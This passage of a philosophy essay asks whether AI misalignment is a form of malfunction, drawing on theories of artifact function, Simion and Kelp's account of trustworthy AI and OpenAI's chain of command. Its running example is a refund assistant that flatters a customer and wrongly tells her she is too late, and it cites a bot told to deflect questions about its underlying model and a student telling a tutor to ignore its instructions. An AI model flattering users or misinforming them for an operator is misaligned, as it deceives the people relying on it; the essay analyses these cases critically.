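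Baker seems to disagree, since she calls function and malfunction normative and describes a malfunction as a kind of error. She finds normativity wherever there is room for error, but also wherever something could thwart an intention or frustrate a desire. The jammed switch frustrates the interrogator's desire to give shocks, but it doesn't follow that he should have been able to give them. Millikan could accept that malfunction is normative in this sense. Baker says she has no theory of normativity, so it is hard to tell whether she means anything more.

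However, Baker rejects the assumption that a normative notion cannot describe the world. She compares malfunctions to things like debts and driving licences, which could not exist unless people had beliefs, desires and intentions. For her, a dead telephone line is as much a part of the world as the telephone. The comparison with debt helps the argument that malfunction is a descriptive notion. An accountant can establish from the books that Ann owes Bob forty pounds, which is a claim about what she is supposed to pay. The accountant can do this without thinking that Ann ought to pay, for example if Bob is a loan shark.

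### Whose reason it is

Franssen makes a stronger claim, that a reason for action is part of what "malfunctioning" means. He starts from the philosopher Jonathan Dancy's account of normative facts. On this account, a normative fact is the fact that something makes a difference to what someone should do, believe or desire. In simplified form, Franssen's analysis of malfunction is:

To call an artifact a malfunctioning K is to say that anyone who wants what Ks are for has a reason, because of the artifact's features, not to use it as a K.

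Here K is a kind of artifact with a particular job, such as a kettle. The reason applies to people who have the relevant aim. Franssen imagines someone with a burnt-out iron who wants a paperweight. This person has no reason to avoid using the iron as one, and it is even slightly better than a working iron because nobody will need it for ironing.

By the same reasoning, even if the retailer is happy to leave the refund assistant running, that doesn't count against calling it a malfunctioning artifact. If the assistant is for telling customers the shop's terms, its defect only has to give a reason to people who want customers to know those terms, and a retailer that wants something else is like the owner of the iron.

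The reason need not be conclusive either. Franssen points out that the bank robber with the jammed gun may still use it, since waving it may be enough. Similarly, a customer who knows the assistant tends to agree with people might still consult it at midnight, when nobody is answering the phone, and check the answer in the morning.

Franssen also gives a shorter version, which says only that a person has a reason not to use the artifact as a K. This version must specify the kind of reason, as the torture machine shows. Everyone has a moral reason not to give prisoners shocks with a machine that works perfectly, so if moral reasons counted, the working machine would be malfunctioning too. Franssen means reasons of practical rationality, which come from a person's aims. He denies any general connection between malfunction and moral reasons, since using a broken artifact may be no more dangerous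 to bystanders than using a working one. He does think some artifacts, such as public litter baskets, are morally good, but the reason to promote their use doesn't depend on what anyone wants.

If this is the only sense in which malfunction is normative, it does little to weaken the descriptive argument, because someone with no use for a kettle can still establish that a broken one is a poor choice for people who want tea.

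The reason is also probably not part of the meaning of "malfunctioning". Some philosophers think that a wicked aim gives a person no reason even to choose effective means. They could say without contradiction that the interrogator's machine is malfunctioning and that he has no reason to prefer a working one.

A reason against using an artifact is also not enough to show that it is malfunctioning. A twelve-year-old has a good reason not to drive herself to school, even if the car works. In another of Franssen's examples, a sugar cube is useless for flying from Amsterdam to Dublin, but it isn't a malfunctioning aeroplane, because nobody designed it to fly. His own analysis therefore relies on a fact about the past to distinguish malfunction from mere uselessness.

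Other philosophers explain the norm differently. Scheele argues that proper functions give people "institutional reasons" for using things in certain ways, which suggests that the reason comes from a social practice rather than one user's aims. Vaesen (2006), in *How Norms In Technology Ought To Be Interpreted*, doubts that reasons can explain the norms for artifacts and proposes an account based on interpretation and dispositions.

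People sometimes say that an artifact "ought" to do something, for example that a cold kettle ought to have boiled by now. Franssen thinks this is a mistake if taken literally, because artifacts don't act for reasons. He takes the speaker to mean that she is justified in expecting the kettle to boil. Her justification may be that people have tested such kettles, or that the maker or the shop promised it would work. A promise creates a moral obligation, but it falls on whoever made the promise, not on the kettle. If the woman who asked about her refund says that the assistant ought to have told her the truth, she may mean that the lab promised an honest assistant and broke its word.

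### Bad watches and good burglars

Even if "malfunctioning" is descriptive, "bad" seems to follow easily from it. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre argued that if a watch is grossly inaccurate, it follows that it is a bad watch. The premise is factual, and the conclusion looks like an evaluation. An essay in *The New York Review of Books* explains that such an inference seems to work for watches because one can say what a watch is for. It adds that moral philosophers as different as David Hume, G. E. Moore and R. M. Hare denied that anyone could say what human beings are for.

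Whether calling something a "bad watch" means more than that it fails as a watch depends partly on the grammar of "bad". In *Good and Evil* (1956), Geach distinguished adjectives like "red" from adjectives like "good", which he called *attributive* because what they mean depends on the noun they modify. "Big" is also attributive, since a big flea is not a big animal. If one person sees that a distant object is red, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes sees that it is a car, they can conclude together that it is a red car. They couldn't combine "it is good" and "it is a car" in the same way to conclude that it is a good car.

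Geach holds that "good" and "bad" are always attributive and mainly descriptive. Someone who calls a man a good burglar is not praising him. The description would affect someone's choice only if they wanted a burglar, as a commando leader might for a special job. By the same reasoning, an engineer can call the torture machine a bad one after its switch jams without wishing it were better.

Geach was attacking the view, which *Meaning and Deeds* traces chiefly to Hare, that to call something good is to commend it. Hare replied that Geach's best examples use *functional words*, whose meaning one can't fully explain without saying what the thing is for. "Watch" is such a word, so its meaning supplies a standard for good watches. Since "man" is not a functional word, Hare thought the speaker had to supply the standard in "good man".

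Hare's reply does not refute the watch argument, but it limits its scope. "Customer-service assistant" is a functional word, so if something gives enough wrong answers, one can infer that it is a bad customer-service assistant. "General-purpose model" is closer to "man", and someone who asks whether a model is good will probably have to say what she wants it for.

According to *Functional Words, Facts and Values* (1976), Hare also hinted that judgements like "this is a bad watch" are not genuine evaluations. The article rejects this hint but defers the refutation. Either position fits the view that malfunction is factual. If Hare was right, calling a watch bad is no more evaluative than calling it slow. If he was wrong, the judgement is evaluative, but one can still establish it by comparing the watch with an accurate clock.

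The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright explained how such judgements can be true or false. In *Instrumental and Technical Goodness*, he considers a man carving meat who calls one knife better than another because it is sharper. This judgement rests on two claims. The first is that the sharper knife cuts more smoothly, which is a causal claim the man could be wrong about. The second is that the knife that cuts more smoothly is better, which follows logically from his wanting smooth slices. So his judgement is true or false even though it depends on what he wants. If he preferred a knife only because it had belonged to his grandfather, he couldn't be mistaken, but he wouldn't be judging how well it served its purpose.

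Von Wright also notices that English speakers tend to call a tool "poor" when it serves its purpose badly, and "bad" when using it has some other unwelcome effect. A hammer whose handle keeps breaking is poor, while one that drives nails efficiently but damages the wood might be called bad. In this sense, "bad watch" does mean more than that the thing fails as a watch, since a watch that keeps perfect time but gives its wearer a rash could be a bad watch. This kind of badness is close to what Floridi and colleagues call misfunction.

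A poor artifact is also different from a malfunctioning one. *Functional Words, Facts and Values* compares two augers for boring holes in wood. One bores badly. The other currently bores even worse, but only because it needs sharpening or repair, and afterwards it might be much the better of the two. A carpenter who needs a hole now should use the first, though perhaps only the second has a fault that a repair would fix. Similarly, a small, cheap language model that writes dull summaries may be working as well as its makers intended, while a far more capable one is malfunctioning because of a mistake in its latest update.

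A thing can also be bad without being a bad example of its kind. Pigden, in *Geach on 'Good'*, gives the example of a nuclear missile that is very good as a missile but that many people think is simply evil. He concludes that Geach was wrong to say that "bad" always depends on a noun for its meaning. "This AI system is bad" is therefore ambiguous. It may mean that the system does its job badly, which a report of malfunction would support, or that the system is a bad thing to have in the world, which such a report doesn't show, as the example of the jammed torture machine shows.

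### Thresholds and conditions

A kettle that stays cold is malfunctioning, but it is less clear whether one that takes nine minutes is. Von Wright observes that "smooth" is vague although "smoother" is not, and that "good knife" is exactly as vague as the description behind it. The same applies to accuracy. Suppose two shops' assistants each answer 2,000 test questions about returns, and the first gets 60 wrong (3%) and the second 20 (1%). The second did better on this test regardless of anyone's values, but whether the first is malfunctioning depends on how many errors are too many.

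Somebody may have fixed the limit beforehand. If the shop's contract allows errors in 2% of answers, the first assistant exceeds it, and anyone can confirm this by dividing 60 by 2,000. Whoever chose 2% presumably made an evaluative judgement, weighing customers' losses against the cost of a better assistant. But one can apply the limit without repeating or accepting that judgement. A council has to weigh pedestrians' safety against drivers' time when it sets a speed limit of 30 miles an hour, but a camera reading is enough to show that a car doing 41 has exceeded it.

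If nobody set a limit, the person who says the first assistant is malfunctioning has to supply one. She could take it from existing practice, for instance by finding out how often human staff at similar shops get the policy wrong, and her claim would still be descriptive. Or she may mean that 3% is more than customers should have to put up with. The retailer could then accept all her figures and still reject her conclusion, because they disagree about what customers are entitled to.

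Normal conditions raise the same issue. Franssen thinks it odd to say that a disposable lighter is malfunctioning when it runs out, since everyone knew from the start that it would. He also says that a computer with a virus is malfunctioning for someone who can only use the software that came with it, but works as reliably as ever for someone who knows how to remove the virus. Similarly, the refund assistant works for a customer who has learned to ask it only neutral questions.

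This makes the verdict depend on the user's skill, but it can still be factual if the shop has said how much skill the assistant requires. It becomes evaluative when the shop has said nothing and a critic argues that the shop *should* have allowed for unskilled customers, as Ford should have allowed for rear-end collisions.

### Functions with values in them

Designers sometimes intend an artifact to be honest, fair or good. Their intention is a fact about them, but whether the artifact succeeds may not be a descriptive question, because answering it may depend on knowing what fairness or goodness requires.

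Imagine two banks that use AI systems to decide who gets a loan. The first bank's managers want applicants with the same income, debts and repayment record to get the same decision wherever they live. Testers can check this by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the address. The second bank's managers want the system to treat applicants fairly, whatever fairness turns out to require, and have not listed specific requirements.

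Suppose each system turns down a nurse who has just moved from abroad and has no repayment record in the country. The first bank's system performed its function if it would have turned down an otherwise identical applicant from any other address. To say whether the second bank's system performed its function, one must decide whether it is unfair to refuse someone for lacking a record that she has had no chance to build. The managers' emails may prove that they wanted fairness, but if the managers never thought about newcomers, the emails won't settle this question. Even if the managers did have a view about newcomers, it could be wrong, because they intended the system to be fair, not to match their own opinion of fairness.

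One way to tell which intention people had is to ask what they would say about the system if they changed their minds about what is fair. The second bank's managers would say that it had been getting some cases wrong all along. The first bank's managers, if they dropped their rule about addresses, would more naturally say that they now wanted it to do something different.

Some intentions refer to values but are still descriptive. A bank might want decisions that most people in the country would call fair, and a survey could show whether it got them. Pigden's account of "good" helps explain the difference. Roughly, he says that a good X is or does, to a satisfactory degree, what Xs are required to be or do. The requirements may come from custom, someone's interests or morality. He sees nothing mysterious in the claim that something meets these requirements, as long as they are ones that actual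 people have or depend on such requirements. The difficulty arises only with requirements that hold regardless of what anyone requires.

The descriptive argument therefore works for the first bank's system but not for the second's. Premise 1 is true of both, because each bank's intention is a fact, but premise 2 is true only of the first. If there are facts about fairness, the second system's failure is also a fact, but nobody can establish it without judging what is fair.

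AI developers have intentions of both kinds. A rule against revealing an operator's confidential instructions resembles the first bank's, but Askell and colleagues also hope that Claude will be good, and say they have no special definition of words like "good" in mind. Honesty is somewhere in between. Deciding whether a tactful silence is dishonest may take a moral judgement, but deciding whether the refund assistant gave the right deadline does not.

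### If there are no moral facts

Pigden is an error theorist about morality, in the tradition of the philosopher J. L. Mackie. Lossau (2022), in *Mackie and the Meaning of Moral Terms*, divides error theory into a denial that objective values exist and a claim about how people try to refer to such values. Error theorists conclude from these that moral judgements are mostly or entirely false. They think that people who call an act right are trying to attribute to it a property that nothing has.

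Error theory and Baker's definition of malfunction together seem to imply, strangely, that an AI system cannot malfunction if its function is to do what is morally right, whatever that is. If there are no moral facts, no act is morally right, so nothing the system could do would perform its function. Baker does not count a failure as a malfunction if the function is impossible to perform. The system would therefore not be malfunctioning even if it emptied a customer's bank account, just as the amulet that was meant to protect its owner does not malfunction when it fails to do so.

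This inference needs one more step, because Baker's clause requires only that the function be *physically* possible, and no law of physics rules out moral facts. If moral facts could not have existed under any circumstances, that includes all physically possible circumstances, so the clause applies. But if there just happen to be no moral facts, the function may still be physically possible, and the clause then excludes nothing. In that case, the system fails at its function whatever it does, so it malfunctions every time a competent person tries to use it for that function in the intended conditions.

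One could prevent this second result by changing the clause to exclude functions that nothing can perform in the actual world, which would fit Baker's own examples of impossible functions. But neither result is very useful, because if such a system never malfunctions or always does, the word "malfunction" no longer distinguishes a system that helps a customer from one that robs her.

People who deny that there are moral facts need not be error theorists. On a view like Hare's, to call an act right is mainly to prescribe it rather than describe it, so one can call acts right or wrong without believing in moral facts. Someone with this view could say that the system did wrong when it emptied the account, and therefore failed to do what it was for. But her report would be partly a prescription, so someone who knew everything about the system and the lab's intentions could reject it without making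 a factual mistake.

All this applies only to the function of doing what is morally right, and a lab is unlikely to give a system only that function. If the lab also intends the system never to move a customer's money without her permission, then emptying her account without it is a malfunction whether or not there are moral facts, and could be confirmed from the bank's records.

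## Systems that do their job when the job is harmful

The secret police's shock machine is harmless while its switch is stuck and becomes dangerous again once somebody repairs it. Some AI systems also harm people by doing well what their makers built them to do, though less severely. Philosophers have debated such systems mainly in an exchange about Simion and Kelp's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence* (2023), which uses theories of function to explain what AI systems ought to do.

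### Obligations from functions

Many philosophers hold that a person needs goodwill or a good character to be trustworthy, and a self-driving car probably has neither. Simion and Kelp propose instead that being trustworthy means having a strong enough disposition to meet one's obligations. On their account, an AI system's obligations come from its functions.

An artifact's functions can be design functions, etiological functions or both. In Simion and Kelp's version, an etiological function also requires that the past success benefited somebody. Cutting is both a design function and an etiological function of a kitchen knife.

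Simion and Kelp's main example is an AI system for diagnosing cancer that cannot recognise the simplest and most common tumours, because its design leaves them out. In a worse version, the designers add a line of code that makes the system crash whenever it encounters one. Both versions work as designed. But diagnostic systems continue to exist partly because they recognise tumours, so Simion and Kelp say that such a system is malfunctioning etiologically.

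They hold that etiological norms override design norms when the two conflict. Their reason is that reliable success matters most in anything with a function, and working as the designer intended doesn't guarantee it. They add that when people find a more reliable way for an artifact to do its job, designers tend to adopt it in later models.

### Whether history should override design

This reasoning is persuasive when the designer wants what earlier users wanted but has chosen a poor way of achieving it. A knife-maker who picks a steel that goes blunt in a week still wanted a knife that cuts. The reasoning is much less persuasive when the designer wants something different. Suppose a company builds a video recommender to help people stop watching at bedtime. If earlier recommenders survived because they kept people watching, the override rule implies that the new one malfunctions whenever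 someone turns it off and goes to sleep.

Simion and Kelp could reply that the bedtime recommender belongs to a new type, with no history to override its design. But then what the rule implies depends on how one describes the type. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) notes that a more specific description of an artifact's technical function picks out a narrower kind. Suppose a hospital orders a system to find only the rare tumours its doctors tend to miss, and leaves the common ones to another program. The system has the same flaw as Simion and Kelp's example if it is described as a cancer diagnostic system, but works perfectly if it is described as a detector of rare tumours.

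The second description is surely better, but it is better because of what the hospital and the designers wanted. History can override design only after somebody has chosen the type, and the designer's intention often guides that choice. Simion and Kelp's own system seems clearly defective partly because we imagine its makers offered it as an ordinary diagnostic tool.

### Recommenders and credit scores

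The philosopher Rune Nyrup objected that a system can fulfil functions of both kinds and still not deserve anyone's trust. One of his examples is the recommender systems that choose what people see next on video and shopping sites. Companies build them to increase viewing or sales, and keep them because they succeed. In *Captivating algorithms*, Seaver reported from fieldwork that American developers of such systems tended to describe their purpose as "hooking" people. But a recommender may hold people's attention by making them angry, or by leading them to more and more extreme videos.

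The function of keeping people watching meets Simion and Kelp's requirement that past success *benefited* somebody, because it benefits the platform, which sells advertising. If only benefits to viewers counted, we would have to decide whether people are better off for the hours they spend watching, and we could no longer identify the function from history alone.

Timms and Spurrett, in *Hostile Scaffolding*, describe a wider class of such artifacts, which change the mental demands of a task in a way that undermines the user's interests and serves someone else's. Their main example is electronic gambling machines. They distinguish these from things that are merely inefficient or unreliable, such as a calendar that wastes more time than it saves but benefits nobody else.

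Regulators have begun to object to recommenders on similar grounds. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that in November 2026 the European Commission accused TikTok of failing to prevent its "For You" feed from drawing users into runs of videos about topics such as sadness and body image. An official said the investigation was addressing a business model built mainly on engagement. Regulators want TikTok to stop relying on viewing time when it recommends videos, according to Chan (2026), in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*. The findings are preliminary, and TikTok calls them "fundamentally inaccurate". Even if they are all correct, they don't show that the feed fails to hold attention.

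ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by YouTube and Meta was a substantial factor in harming a young woman, and awarded her $3 million in damages. Both companies have appealed. The woman's lawyers focused on design features that hold users' attention, such as autoplay, which is working correctly when it starts the next video by itself.

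If TikTok could hold people's attention equally well without the rabbit holes, one might still call the feed a misfunction in Floridi and colleagues' sense, since the harm would be avoidable. But if some people keep watching because of a run of sad videos, the harm is part of how the feed does its job.

Nyrup's other example is credit scoring. A model may be most accurate overall if it closely fits the pattern that most applicants follow and treats a small minority's different pattern as noise. This can happen even when the training data are accurate and representative, so it doesn't require prejudiced assessors like those whose scores SmartCredit copied. Suppose a bank tests two models on 9,500 applicants from a majority and 500 from a minority, with these invented results:

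| | Majority judged correctly | Minority judged correctly | All judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 9,025 (95%) | 300 (60%) | 9,325 (93.25%) |
| Model B | 8,835 (93%) | 450 (90%) | 9,285 (92.85%) |

Model A classifies 40 more applicants correctly than model B, but it misclassifies 200 people in the minority, four times as many. If banks want and keep credit scorers for their overall accuracy, model A fulfils both its design function and its etiological function.

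Simion and Kelp could count avoiding these harms as one of a system's functions only if its designers intended it, and Nyrup points out that some do and others don't. He also compares two recommenders. The makers of the first tried to reduce political polarisation but managed it only slightly, so it fails at one of its design functions, while the makers of the second cared only about engagement, so it fails at none. Simion and Kelp's account then wrongly ranks the second as more trustworthy than the first.

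Appealing to a system's history doesn't clearly help either. Fairness might help explain why fair systems persist, since people may be readier to accept them. Nyrup doubts that concern about bias has slowed the spread of AI enough for this to be true. He also objects that if a type of system persisted because it *convinced* people it was unbiased, the historical account might count that towards the system's trustworthiness, even if it was biased.

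### The trustworthy gang member

Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, presents the recommender as one half of a dilemma. A diagnostic system has a *representational* function, which means it succeeds by getting something right about the world, such as whether a scan shows a tumour. Carter argues that most AI systems don't have this kind of function. The function of YouTube's recommender is to keep people watching, and the function of AlphaCode, a Google DeepMind system for competitive programming, is to write code that solves problems.

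If all functions create obligations that matter for trust, then YouTube's recommender is maximally trustworthy as long as it keeps people watching, even by recommending conspiracy theories. If only representational functions create such obligations, the recommender no longer qualifies as trustworthy, but neither does AlphaCode. Carter sees no good reason to group the two together.

Restricting the account to representational functions wouldn't solve the problem, because predicting who will repay a loan is a representational function. Model A predicts repayment correctly for more applicants than model B, but it treats the minority worse.

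Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, accept that non-representational functions count, but reply that trustworthiness is relative to a task. YouTube's recommender can be maximally trustworthy at keeping people watching, but it isn't trustworthy at preventing conspiracy theories, because that isn't one of its functions. They compare it to a gang member who swiftly kills someone on his boss's orders, which is abhorrent but makes him a trustworthy gang member. Geach made much the same point about the good burglar.

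Kelp and Simion agree that morality matters here, but they think it governs what people do with the system. If a recommender promotes conspiracy theories, in their view that is a reason to use it cautiously, change how it works, or stop using it, but it doesn't affect how trustworthy the recommender is.

This position is consistent, and it matches what most people would say about the shock machine. But it makes "trustworthy" mean less than many people want. Simion and Kelp wanted to explain why official lists of what makes AI trustworthy include properties like justice and safety. On their account, an AI system should be just only to the extent that being just helps explain why systems of its type continue to exist. That may not be true of credit scorers, and an official who asks for trustworthy credit scoring presumably wants more than the kind of trustworthiness a gang member can have.

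### Whether a function creates an obligation

Choi, in *The Trustworthiness of AI*, doubts that functions create obligations at all. He imagines a bioengineer creating a woman whose mind is set on navigating vehicles all her life, and who survives because she navigates well. Choi thinks she still has no obligation to navigate, and neither does the AI in a car's navigation system, although people programmed it to navigate and it continues to exist because it navigates.

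Choi considers several ways to supply the missing obligation. If the AI has a positive attitude towards navigating well, then navigating well is rational for it, but that doesn't make it obligatory. Perhaps the AI must protect its own existence, as in Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, and can do so only by working properly. One could explain why it must protect itself by saying that it must exist in order to benefit people, but this is circular if the only ground for it is that people programmed the AI to benefit them. An appeal to virtue might work, since some philosophers think people ought to exercise their core capacities in order to live well, but Simion and Kelp have already rejected virtue as too human a notion to apply to AI.

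Kelp and Simion answer that functions impose weaker obligations than Choi supposes. A navigation system that nobody installs never guides anyone, yet it violates no obligation. Its only obligation is to guide people when it is working normally in normal conditions.

This makes the obligation narrower without explaining why there is one. Choi could ask the same question about the bioengineered woman if she were in a car with a map and a lost driver. A better answer would be to use "obligation" as Millikan and Neander use "norm", to mean only a standard that a thing can fall short of. If the woman takes a wrong turning, she falls short of what the bioengineer intended, but she hasn't done anything wrong. The thesis that misalignment is malfunction needs only this kind of standard, so it can survive Choi's objection, but such a standard doesn't give anyone a reason to want a recommender to meet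 it.

Choi also objects that, on this account, doing good beyond its obligations doesn't make a system more trustworthy. For example, a recommender might happen to steer people away from conspiracy theories, although nobody designed or kept it for that. Kelp and Simion reply that a nursery that serves healthier food than another may be more trustworthy even if both obey the law, because moral and social norms also apply to nurseries. This reply doesn't help with the recommender, because on their account moral norms don't affect how trustworthy an AI system is. They would have to rely on their other reply, that good that really goes beyond obligations makes no difference to trustworthiness. For example, a nursery that gives children a sticker at the end of the week is nicer than one that doesn't, but no more trustworthy.

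### Norms from social practices

Nyrup accepts that trustworthiness is a disposition to meet obligations, but he derives an AI system's obligations from the norms that *should* govern its role in a social practice, such as medical diagnosis, rather than from its functions. One purpose of diagnosis is to help patients understand their condition and decide on treatment. If doctors can explain a system's diagnosis, the system needn't be able to. But if doctors come to rely on the system so heavily that they lose the understanding they need, on Nyrup's view it is obliged to explain its diagnoses.

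Kelp and Simion doubt that this helps with recommenders. If the purpose of the practice is to recommend videos people will watch, YouTube's recommender may serve it perfectly while promoting conspiracy theories. Nyrup recognises that practices can have unjust ends, and suggests defining a social practice as one that benefits everyone or lets people hold each other appropriately accountable. Kelp and Simion reply that recommending videos on YouTube might then not be a social practice, and the recommender would then get no obligations from it.

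They also consider the view that moral norms apply to AI systems because they take over human roles in social practices. They object that machines took over human roles in factories long ago, and it is implausible that moral norms apply to a machine on a production line. Nyrup could answer that a machine that takes over a role takes on only some of the worker's obligations. A machine that replaces a welder needn't be polite, but it isn't absurd to say that it ought not to burn passers-by.

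Nyrup's proposal has a different drawback for anyone who wants to report misalignment as a fact, because applying it requires deciding which norms *should* govern a practice. Two people could agree on how a recommender works, what its makers wanted and why the platform keeps it, and still disagree about whether it does what it should.

### Misaligned without malfunctioning

Whether a harmful recommender is a counterexample to the thesis depends on the definition of misalignment. A recommender that holds attention by making people miserable is misaligned on definitions that refer to human values or welfare, like Boge's or Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's. But it isn't malfunctioning if holding attention is its function, by design and by history. The same is true of model A and the swindler's chatbot. The thesis is then false, because some misaligned systems perform their functions well.

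Under a definition like Dung's, which refers to designers' goals, these systems are neither misaligned nor malfunctioning, so they are not counterexamples. If the bank had also wanted its model to be as accurate for the minority as for everyone else, model A would be both misaligned and malfunctioning.

If misalignment is defined by values or welfare, evidence of malfunction isn't always available. A critic can't show that TikTok's feed is misaligned just by showing what it is for and testing whether it does that. She needs a claim about what is good for the people who watch it, which TikTok can dispute without disputing anything about how the feed works. The advantage of her definition is that a platform can't answer her by proving that its recommender works as intended.

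Defining misalignment by designers' goals keeps the link between misalignment and malfunction in these cases. But under that definition, making AI systems aligned would not protect viewers from a company that wants them to keep watching whatever the harm.

One could try to keep both the thesis and a definition based on values by saying that every AI system has the function of serving people well, whatever its makers wanted, so the harmful recommender is malfunctioning. But neither its design nor its history gives it that function, which would have to come from a view about what such systems *ought* to be for. Calling the recommender broken would then express the same moral judgement as calling it harmful, and an engineer could not establish that judgement by testing the recommender.

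Even a system with an unsound purpose may do its technical job. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (2026) distinguishes an artifact's *effect function* from its *purpose function*. An electric screwdriver's effect function is to tighten or loosen screws, and its purpose function might be to hang a painting. The paper discusses a system that classifies photographs of faces to detect criminality. The system may sort the photographs as its makers trained it to, but its categories have no basis in what researchers know about crime. If faces carry no information about criminality, then by Baker's definition the system isn't malfunctioning, any more than the software for spotting dishonest job applicants was. An innocent person whom the police stop because of the system has a serious complaint even if it isn't malfunctioning.

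## When designers, operators and users intend different functions

A platform wants its recommender to keep a viewer watching, and the viewer wants it to find her one good film before bed. They may agree about how the system works, but they intend different things for it. The parties to the refund case also wanted different things from the assistant, and its training history adds another standard:

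| Source of function | What the assistant was supposed to do | What it did | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer (the lab) | Help users and be honest with them | Wrongly told a customer that she was too late for a refund | Malfunctioned |
| Operator (the retailer) | Settle complaints cheaply | Disposed of a complaint at no cost | Worked properly |
| User (the customer) | Tell her what the shop owed her | Left her believing that it owed her nothing | Malfunctioned |
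| Training history | Give replies that raters liked | Agreed with her warmly and without hedging | Worked properly |

Someone could check each row without deciding which party should get its way. Two rows favour the assistant and two don't, but a majority would not determine whether it works. Adding a row for the retailer's parent company, which also likes cheap settlements, would not make the assistant work any better.

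The retailer's row is the least certain, because the retailer's managers may have taken honesty for granted. If they did not, and would have accepted the false answer as long as no newspaper printed it, one could say that the assistant malfunctioned for some parties and not for others. One could also give some parties' intentions priority, look for a function they all intended, or deny that the assistant had a definite function.

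### Malfunction for someone

If malfunction is always malfunction *for* someone, the assistant malfunctioned for the lab and the customer but worked for the retailer, much as a coat can fit one person and be too small for another. Similarly, when Dennett's coin device accepts a quarter-balboa, that is an error for an owner in the United States but not for one in Panama.

Such claims are still descriptive, because someone with no sympathy for the customer can establish that the assistant failed to do what she was using it for. They also suggest a revised thesis, that a system is misaligned *with a party* if and only if it fails to perform a function it has from that party. Critics would then have to name the party each time, so they could no longer switch between sources of function without saying so.

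LaCroix partly supports this approach, arguing that misalignment can arise from conflict between people with a stake in a system, as well as from badly specified objectives or missing information. A system that performs almost perfectly and is open to inspection can still be misaligned because it pursues one group's goals at another's expense.

But LaCroix's account also covers people who neither build nor use the system. For example, predictive policing software that relies on biased arrest records affects the residents of heavily policed streets. They didn't design, deploy or use the software, so they gave it no function, and it can't malfunction for them. It can still be misaligned with them, so the revised thesis is false for people in their position.

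Relative verdicts also do little to help someone who has to act. A judge deciding whether the lab supplied a defective product can't answer that it was defective for the customer and sound for the retailer. Nearly every useful system also malfunctions for somebody. A model that refuses to write a fraudster's letters malfunctions for the fraudster, but that is no reason to repair it.

LaCroix calls alignment a "relational and evaluative judgment". A judgement can be relational without being evaluative, since it is a plain fact that a coat is too small for Ann. Judging alignment becomes evaluative when someone asks whether a system is aligned *enough*, and who should bear the burden of making it more aligned. LaCroix thinks institutions have to keep negotiating these questions.

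*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to reach a single verdict while considering the user, the developer, society and the AI assistant itself. An assistant is misaligned if it disproportionately favours one of them to another's detriment. It might put its own goals or its developer's interests ahead of the user or society. It might also help a user to harm society, or restrict a user's freedom too much for the sake of a collective goal such as national security.

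This account handles a case that the revised thesis misses. Suppose a user asks an assistant for five hundred invented letters objecting to her neighbour's extension, and it writes them well. The assistant works for her but harms everyone who relies on the planning system. However, the account has no separate role for an operator. The refund case fits best if we count the retailer as a developer, because the assistant favoured the retailer's interests over the user's.

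It is a fact that the retailer kept the price of a kettle at the customer's expense. But every shop assistant favours the shop a little, for instance by recommending the kettles it sells. Whether this one favoured the shop *disproportionately* depends on what the customer could fairly expect. The four-party account therefore gives a single verdict, but a partly evaluative one.

### OpenAI's chain of command

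Another way to get a single verdict is to rank the parties and use the higher-ranked party's purpose when purposes conflict. Simion and Kelp's override rule ranks an artifact's history above its design. AI companies instead rank the people who instruct their models.

OpenAI calls its ranking the *chain of command*. In the October 2025 version of its specification, OpenAI gave every instruction one of five levels of authority, from highest to lowest:

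1. *Root:* rules in the specification, mostly prohibitions, that nobody can override in a conversation.
2. *System:* rules that OpenAI itself can vary, for example by product or by the user's age.
3. *Developer:* instructions from the business that builds a product on the model, in other words the operator.
4. *User:* instructions from the person using the product.
5. *Guideline:* defaults that even a hint from the context can override.

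A higher-priority instruction overrides a lower-priority one that conflicts with its wording or implied intent. Text on a web page that the model reads has no authority by default.

OpenAI places many of its own preferences at the two lowest levels of this ranking, so its wishes don't always come first. For example, it prefers that its models not swear by default, but a user who asks for a realistic pirate implicitly overrides this.

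Operators usually prevail over users. In one of OpenAI's examples, an operator sets the model up as a maths tutor that gives a school student hints rather than solutions. The student tells it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem. OpenAI wants the model to give another hint, which is easy to accept because the student will probably learn more algebra that way.

In a less comfortable example, an operator doesn't want people to know that its bot, Fred, runs on GPT-4, and tells it to say that it doesn't know or to deflect the question. When a user asks, OpenAI's approved reply is that Fred isn't sure. By this ranking, the model works properly even though it gives a false answer to a direct question.

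If the lab had adopted the same ranking, the refund assistant would still have malfunctioned. OpenAI made honesty and factual accuracy user-level defaults, which an operator can override only with an explicit instruction. The retailer asked for cheap settlements but didn't tell the assistant to misinform anyone.

The verdict would be less certain if the retailer had written, "Tell anyone who asks after a month that they are too late." That instruction is explicit, so it could override the defaults. But the root rules also require models to avoid breaking the law, and misleading customers about refunds may be illegal where the shop trades. OpenAI also says that using a model to mislead people may breach its usage policies, and that it can act against an operator's account. In a country with weak consumer law, the assistant might therefore be working properly according to the ranking even though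 the retailer was breaking OpenAI's terms.

OpenAI has since revised the specification. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published with the version of 29 October 2026, the company says it wants models to use good judgement in situations that their instructions don't address. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, says most rules remain defaults that users and operators can change.

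The new version also bears on the refund assistant's habit of agreeing. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), people can explicitly ask a model to take a particular point of view, but OpenAI doesn't want the model to assume they want this just because it thinks they would like to hear it. The customer's remark that she had probably left it too late was not a request for agreement.

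OpenAI did move one rule, the duty to limit a task's side effects, from the root level to the user level, where a user can explicitly waive it. Suppose a user tells an agent to tidy her files and not to worry about side effects, and it deletes her old tax returns. She would have a better case for calling this a malfunction under the older version. The difference may be small in practice. Mowshowitz reports an AI model's opinion that users could already do much the same.

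In 2025 OpenAI told its models to follow the version of the specification used in their training and to ignore earlier and later versions. If a company treats its specification this way, revising the text doesn't make an old model defective.

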